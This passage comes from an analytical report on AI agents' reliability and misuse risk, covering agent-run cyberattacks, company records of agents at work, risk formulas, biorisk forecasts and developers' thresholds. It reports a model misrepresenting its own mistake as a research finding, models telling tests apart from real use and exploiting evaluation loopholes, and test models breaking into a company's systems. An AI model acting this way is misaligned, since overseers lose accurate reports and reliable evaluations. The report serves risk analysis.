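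Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026) describes eight agents that stole data and took over accounts during four days in July 2026, with little human supervision. The claim comes from the Israeli security company Dream, and the article repeats it second-hand from the Financial Times. If it is accurate, the agents kept up an attack on a government network for much longer than the test networks required.

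Also in July, according to Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The models took more than 17,000 actions without an attacker directing them, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

### What the published cases leave out

Investigators can report only the attacks that somebody detects. The way each case came to light also limited what they could learn about it.

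| Case | How investigators learned of it | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic monitored the use of its own model | Whether the group also used other companies' models |
| Attacks on firewalls | The attacker left plans and victims' data on a public server | What a more careful attacker would have done with the same AI |
| JADEPUFFER | Sysdig captured the commands that passed through the first server | Which model the attacker used and what its instructions were |
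| Symantec's agent | The attackers used a decoy AI service | Whether its attacks worked |
| British schools | Bitdefender studied commands on the victims' machines | Whether an agent or a person passed the model's commands on |

None of these sources gives the number of failed attempts by all attackers who use agents, so nobody can calculate a general success rate. Suppose agents make 1,000 attacks, of which 900 fail unnoticed, 70 succeed and are discovered, and 30 succeed unnoticed. Public reports would then describe 70 successes and no failures, although the true success rate is 10%.

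Detection can also make agents look worse than they are. Amazon saw the firewall attacker's plans because he left them unprotected, and the agent in Symantec's report sent its instructions to a decoy. Attackers who avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in public reports. The published cases may therefore overstate both how often agents get into networks and how careless agent-run operations are.

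The companies that write these reports have commercial interests. A security company can sell more protection if agents seem powerful and independent. Silicon Canals points out that model developers may benefit from the opposite account, which puts more of the responsibility on the human operator. These interests do not make the observations false, and several of the reports include details that weaken their headlines. The interests matter most when a company calls an attack "autonomous" or "first", because those labels depend on how it counts the human contribution.

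Reports of such attacks are becoming more common. When Symantec described the retailer case in November 2026, it had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, with most of the activity in September. Also in November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said in its headline that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Investigators learning to recognise AI-written commands could explain part of the increase. Symantec's count also includes attacks in which AI assisted people without acting as an agent.

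None of these attacks caused mass deaths or a long failure of essential services, but that is only weak evidence that agents' errors prevent catastrophes. If catastrophic attacks happened at random, at an average rate of one a year, 37% of years would still have none. Most of the attackers described here also wanted money or information, and a criminal who hopes to collect a ransom has good reasons to avoid a catastrophe. We therefore can't tell from their attacks how far an agent would get for someone who wanted to cause one.

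## Records of agents in ordinary work

Companies that use agents every day can count failures that never appear in public reports of attacks. Their records also cover real work rather than tests, with instructions that are often vague and results that have to satisfy a colleague. Agents do much worse at this work than on benchmarks, so these records are the strongest current evidence for the sceptics.

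### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish the tasks the company's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves finished models to users.

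A lack of computing power probably caused few of these failures. The heaviest users had bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

OpenAI had described how it measured success in a September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures use the same method, they could differ noticeably from the true success rate. Suppose 20 of every 100 tasks had an uncertain outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 80. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because agents tend to be weakest where results are hard to judge.

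Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can change even if the agents do not. At the rates above, an agent would succeed 52% of the time if it did equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, and 66% of the time if it did three monitoring tasks for every serving task. OpenAI reported in September that researchers had greatly increased their use of agents for monitoring since January, which may explain some of the improvement. But researchers had also begun to delegate longer and higher-level work, which would have lowered the success rate.

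### How much people still do

Success often depended on a person stepping in. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes human direction, so agents working alone could still succeed much less often.

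Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure includes changes where a person corrected one line as well as changes where a person wrote half the program, so it doesn't show that agents would have failed at 88% of the changes without help. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered, people also made decisions in every attack, but agents did most of the work.

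An agent that fails half the time can be well worth using if someone competent checks its work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for a total of 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

It is less clear how much all this use speeds up a whole project. Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining records and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times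 the previous pace, depending on the analysis, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

### Work that Epoch would send back

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the institute's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra failed even though they lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

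*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which models attempted jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools. Epoch scored the results on the points it would use to assess a human employee, and 100% meant that it could safely hand over the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

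The most serious fault came in a pilot experiment, where GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test so few tokens that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities rather than as the result of its own mistake. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but produced a cluttered chart. Models also suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. They did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearly defined.

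Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Models will keep failing a test that drops tasks once they master them, even as agents take over more of the work.

AI agents also fail at most freelance projects, but they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index first appeared, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Opus 4.8. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the models themselves may account for only part of the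 gain.

### Why the companies' horizons look so short

Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into predicted METR time horizons. He then compared these with records from OpenAI and Google of the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time inside each company. For matched models, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

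Naam calculated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so OpenAI's figure must have been about 12 minutes and Google's about 9 minutes. If he used the same company figures for the matched models, the predicted horizons for those models were between six and seven hours.

OpenAI's 46% success rate gives a rough check on the 12-minute figure. If success falls as gradually with task length as it does in METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes. Its 50% horizon would be about 2.3 hours, or one seventeenth of the working week that GPT-6 Astra can reportedly manage on METR's tasks. The gap is large at either success rate, though smaller at 50%.

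These figures do not fit the idea that errors simply compound. If an agent fails a fifth of 12-minute tasks and its chance of failing stays the same from minute to minute, it should complete only about 3% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks in that range. Most of their failures may have had some cause other than length, such as unclear instructions or a missing skill, or researchers may have delegated long tasks only when they expected the agent to succeed.

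Naam discusses the objection that some delegated tasks are impossible. If a tenth were impossible, an agent would need to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the same shallow curve, the 80% horizon for the possible tasks would be about three times as long as the measured one, which would cut the ratio for OpenAI from 33 to about 10. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human timings as large as the typical difference between people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If both corrections favoured the agents, the ratio would still be between four and five.

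The kind of task probably explains much of the rest. Kinniment and colleagues observe that results on METR's costlier tasks come closer to OpenAI's figures. This suggests the original benchmark was unusually easy for agents, rather than that OpenAI's staff use them badly. Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, but Anthropic has not published comparable data.

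He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The rise from 23% to 46% between March and October is evidence against this. It implies that the 50% horizon doubled every 2.8 to 4.6 months, depending on how steeply success falls with task length, which is about as fast as METR's. The two calculations cover different periods and success rates, and changes in what researchers delegate affect both. Agents may be getting better at long tasks faster than they are eliminating failures on short ones.

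### Does the gap carry over to attackers?

GPT-6.2 Astra failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee, yet it took over the British government's hardened test network in all 12 runs. A model's failures at office work are therefore poor evidence that it will fail at hacking. The hacking test had a fixed goal and plenty of feedback, which much of Epoch's work lacked.

Employers also want more than a result that works. Other programmers have to be able to maintain the code, and a chart has to match a style nobody has fully written down. A criminal who needs a program to run once can ignore most of these requirements. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently. The agent would meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. If the criminal needs only three of them, the agent would succeed in 27% of attempts. Real agents tend to fail the same difficult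 requirements repeatedly, so the criminal's chances depend on which three he needs.

Errors of judgement would matter much more to him. GPT-6 Astra's mistake in the pilot experiment would be just as damaging in a secret laboratory, where a group might spend months following up a result caused by faulty equipment. Aum Shinrikyo's members similarly struggled to work out why their biological attacks harmed nobody. An intruder who must stay hidden also needs judgement, because he can rarely tell whether anyone has noticed him.

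Agents' judgement may be improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In some ways ordinary work is easier than an attack. OpenAI's agents have permission to use the systems they work on, researchers answer their questions, and nobody is trying to stop them. A failed task wastes some computing and a researcher's time, but a failed step in an attack may end the campaign. Success rates in ordinary work could therefore overstate agents' chances in attacks on well-defended targets, even though they understate their chances in attacks that need only one crude success.

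The effect of a 46% success rate also depends on whether the attacker can retry failed steps. Suppose a harmful project has ten tasks, each as hard for an agent as OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. An agent that had to complete all ten in a row would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts. If someone could check each task and repeat only the failures, the project would take about 22 task-attempts on average, provided no task was beyond the agent. At 25%, OpenAI's rate for serving code, it would take 40. Even the low success rates in these records would offer little protection against projects that allow such retries.

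Attackers, like OpenAI's researchers, can choose which tasks to delegate. A skilled attacker can give agents the tasks they do well and do the rest himself, so a success rate on tasks chosen this way may be close to his own. A novice is worse at dividing the work, so the failures in these records would hold him back more than they would an expert, unless agents can already do every part of the project well.

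## Expert forecasts, risk models and company thresholds

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, experts have to combine test results and records of agents' ordinary work with judgements about who would attempt an attack, how often, and with what result. Some express their conclusions in words, some as a formula, and some as a single percentage. They also differ in how much weight they give to agents' mistakes.

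### Two views of unreliability in one report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats unreliability mainly as a danger to the people who use AI. Its experts concluded that no combination of known methods makes AI systems reliable enough for critical uses. They worry more about agents than chatbots because agents act without waiting for approval, which gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes. When several agents work together, one can pass its error to the others, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way.

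The experts judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. But agents could not yet plan and book a trip.

The chapter on cyberattacks describes unreliability as a limit on misuse, because the experts judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks. It also describes unreliability as a burden on defenders. Organisations in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, a constraint that attackers do not face. The chapter on biological and chemical weapons gives more weight to other obstacles, such as obtaining equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures.

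Officials have become more alarmed about cyberattacks since these judgements came out in February 2026. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) describes a joint warning in June from American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand officials, who called for urgent action. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The same week, AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported the Zero Energy results. The judgement about long attacks was out of date within ten months of publication.

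### A formula for damage from cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turned expert judgement into a calculation. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, the expected damage per year is

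N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success.

An agent's reliability enters mainly through P. The model divides an attack into steps, using a standard list of 14 types, and assumes that the attacker must succeed at every step included. P is therefore the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before:

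P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If all the steps are equally hard, this is the p^n of the theory of compounding errors.

In one scenario, criminal groups attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. Murray and colleagues estimated that, without AI, about 10 groups would each make about 200 attempts a year, or 2,000 in total. If an attack had five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack did $500,000 of damage, about 63 attempts would succeed, causing $31 million of damage. If AI raised the chance at each step to 60%, about 156 would succeed, causing $78 million. Making each step a fifth more likely to succeed therefore multiplies the damage by about 2.5, far more than the one-fifth increase that would come from making a fifth more attempts.

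To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers first set a baseline, using data mostly from before attackers used AI much. They then asked experts how each factor would change if an AI model could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Each expert gave a best guess and a plausible range. A computer drew thousands of random values from those ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible damage.

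With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but no single factor was the main cause in all of them. The researchers divided each change among the four factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. For example, suppose AI doubles the chance of success, raises the damage per success by half and the number of attackers by a fifth, and leaves the number of attempts unchanged. Total damage grows 3.6 times, and the chance of success accounts for 54% of the growth, damage per success for 32% and the number of attackers for 14%.

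The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any scenario. The estimators expected that the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure would limit how many more attacks a group could make. These estimates count against the idea that attackers will gain most from easy retries. But the model counts attacks on separate victims, so it could leave out an agent's many quick retries within a single attack.

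AI reduced the expected damage in two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The estimators thought AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is close to the sceptical claim. Part of the reduction came from the method, because the estimators gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out some very high values. The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 also suggests at least one state-sponsored group found agents worth using, even though it had to check their output for false claims.

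### Nine experts and five imaginary ones

Most of these estimates came from an AI model. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, the ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

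Both groups worked on the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases more than ten times Claude's estimate. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

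The human experts made mistakes as well. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was assumed to be. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that they relied on judgement because there was so little historical data.

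Questioning human experts in this way takes weeks or months, and agents can improve considerably before a study is finished.

The model also accounts for unreliability only roughly. It compares attackers who use AI with those who don't, but groups attackers who get advice from AI with those who run agents. The benchmark scores record the hardest task an AI model solved in a single try, so they don't show whether it would succeed again or could keep a long attack coherent. Each step of an attack either succeeds or fails in the risk model, so a step that works but exposes the attacker counts as a full success.

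### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Respondents to surveys of biological risk estimate probabilities directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the answers of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, says in a memo that it asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028.

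The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If the risk stayed the same every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

The troubleshooting test measures how well a model advises people on experiments they carry out themselves. Specialists could therefore expect a fivefold rise in risk without assuming that an agent could complete any long task. The OpenAI model that outperformed 94% of experts at virology troubleshooting came close to meeting the condition for that forecast, although beating individual experts is easier than matching a top team.

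The institute later compared forecasts with the results of the 2025 trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology at predicting how much AI would help the novices.

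After seeing the trial's results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that the risk would about double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That would be consistent with a quarter of the present risk coming from people whose chances would rise fivefold, and the rest not depending on novices' success in the laboratory (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2).

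The forecasts also moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone was responding to the same small trial of 2025 models.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research organisation GovAI, combines historical cases with expert judgement to model the risk from a person acting alone. If AI enabled an extra 10 in 100 people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such a person might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

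This model does not distinguish between people who gain the ability from a chatbot's advice and people who gain it from an agent that operates equipment for them. In the model, an agent's unreliability would matter only if it reduced the number of people who succeed. The survey and the model both suggest that capable AI could multiply the risk several times, but both rely on expert judgement, so neither independently confirms the other.

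A survey could separate the effect of AI advice from that of AI execution by asking about the same event twice, once in a world with only chatbots and once in a world with capable agents. The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar method for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* in May and June 2026. It asked forecasters about AI-caused harm and losses from cybercrime, and many of the questions covered different scenarios of AI progress, to estimate how much risk rapid progress would add. The survey closed more than five months before AISI published its Zero Energy results, so the forecasters could not take them into account.

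### What the companies' thresholds measure

AI developers mostly use thresholds instead of probabilities. Under a typical safety framework, the developer must add specified safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The table shows how three of them applied theirs to chemical and biological risks that year.

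| Company | How the framework defines its levels | Models that led to extra precautions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" means that a model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" | GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent |
| Anthropic | AI Safety Levels depend partly on knowledge and abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude Opus 4, the first model released at Level 3 |
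| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels cover several fields, with alerts that warn when a model may be approaching one | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |

In these cases the developers mainly worried that their models could help novices make weapons. A model can give that help by answering questions, so it can cross such a threshold even if it loses track of long tasks. OpenAI's definition of "High" is broad enough to include agents that do part of the work, since they also amplify an existing path to harm.

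Most leading developers also test for abilities that could let an AI system escape human control, such as long-term planning and evading oversight. These tests are relevant to misuse, but they address a different danger, in which the system acts against everyone's wishes. A framework that covers only advice to novices and loss of control could miss an agent that autonomously carries out most of an attack in pursuit of a criminal's aims. OpenAI's framework can cover this kind of danger for cyberattacks, since the company rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability.

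Murray and colleagues object that thresholds measure ability instead of risk. A developer that adds safeguards after a model crosses a threshold still does not know how much the safeguards reduce the expected harm. Thresholds can also miss combinations of abilities. A model that is only fairly good at finding weaknesses, writing programs and repairing its own errors might stay below the threshold for each ability but still be able to complete an attack by using all three.

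### When "it cannot do that" stops working

A developer that releases a model without extra safeguards because it is below a threshold is relying on the model being unable to cause serious harm. In biology, developers could no longer rely on this in 2025, even though nobody had proved that the models were dangerous. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence and described its added safeguards as precautionary.

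Those decisions concerned help with weapons, not the length of task a model could finish. The judgement that AI systems could not carry out long cyberattacks is closer to the sceptical claim, and such an argument can fail quickly. A developer could have cited GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy as evidence of inability, but those failures did not predict how the Astra models would perform a few months later.

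Even for a single model, it takes many failures to show that an attacker could not succeed. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row. AISI's published range tests used about a dozen runs per model. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

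Running a test more times would not help if the test were misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

### The lead over downloadable models

The value of any such argument, or of restricting the strongest models, also depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and their developers cannot recall. If horizons for hacking double every 4.7 months, an open-weight model that trails the leading closed ones by the 4 to 7 months that AISI estimated can complete tasks between about a third and a little over half as long. An attacker who needs a longer horizon may only have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its newest closed model and restricts access would therefore give defenders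 several months to prepare, unless attackers got around the restrictions sooner. Murray and colleagues assume no such delay, because they thought determined attackers could get past most safeguards and so left safeguards out of their calculation.

Specialised AI tools can predict or design biological molecules, and general-purpose agents can now operate some of them for users with less expertise. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools were both. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.
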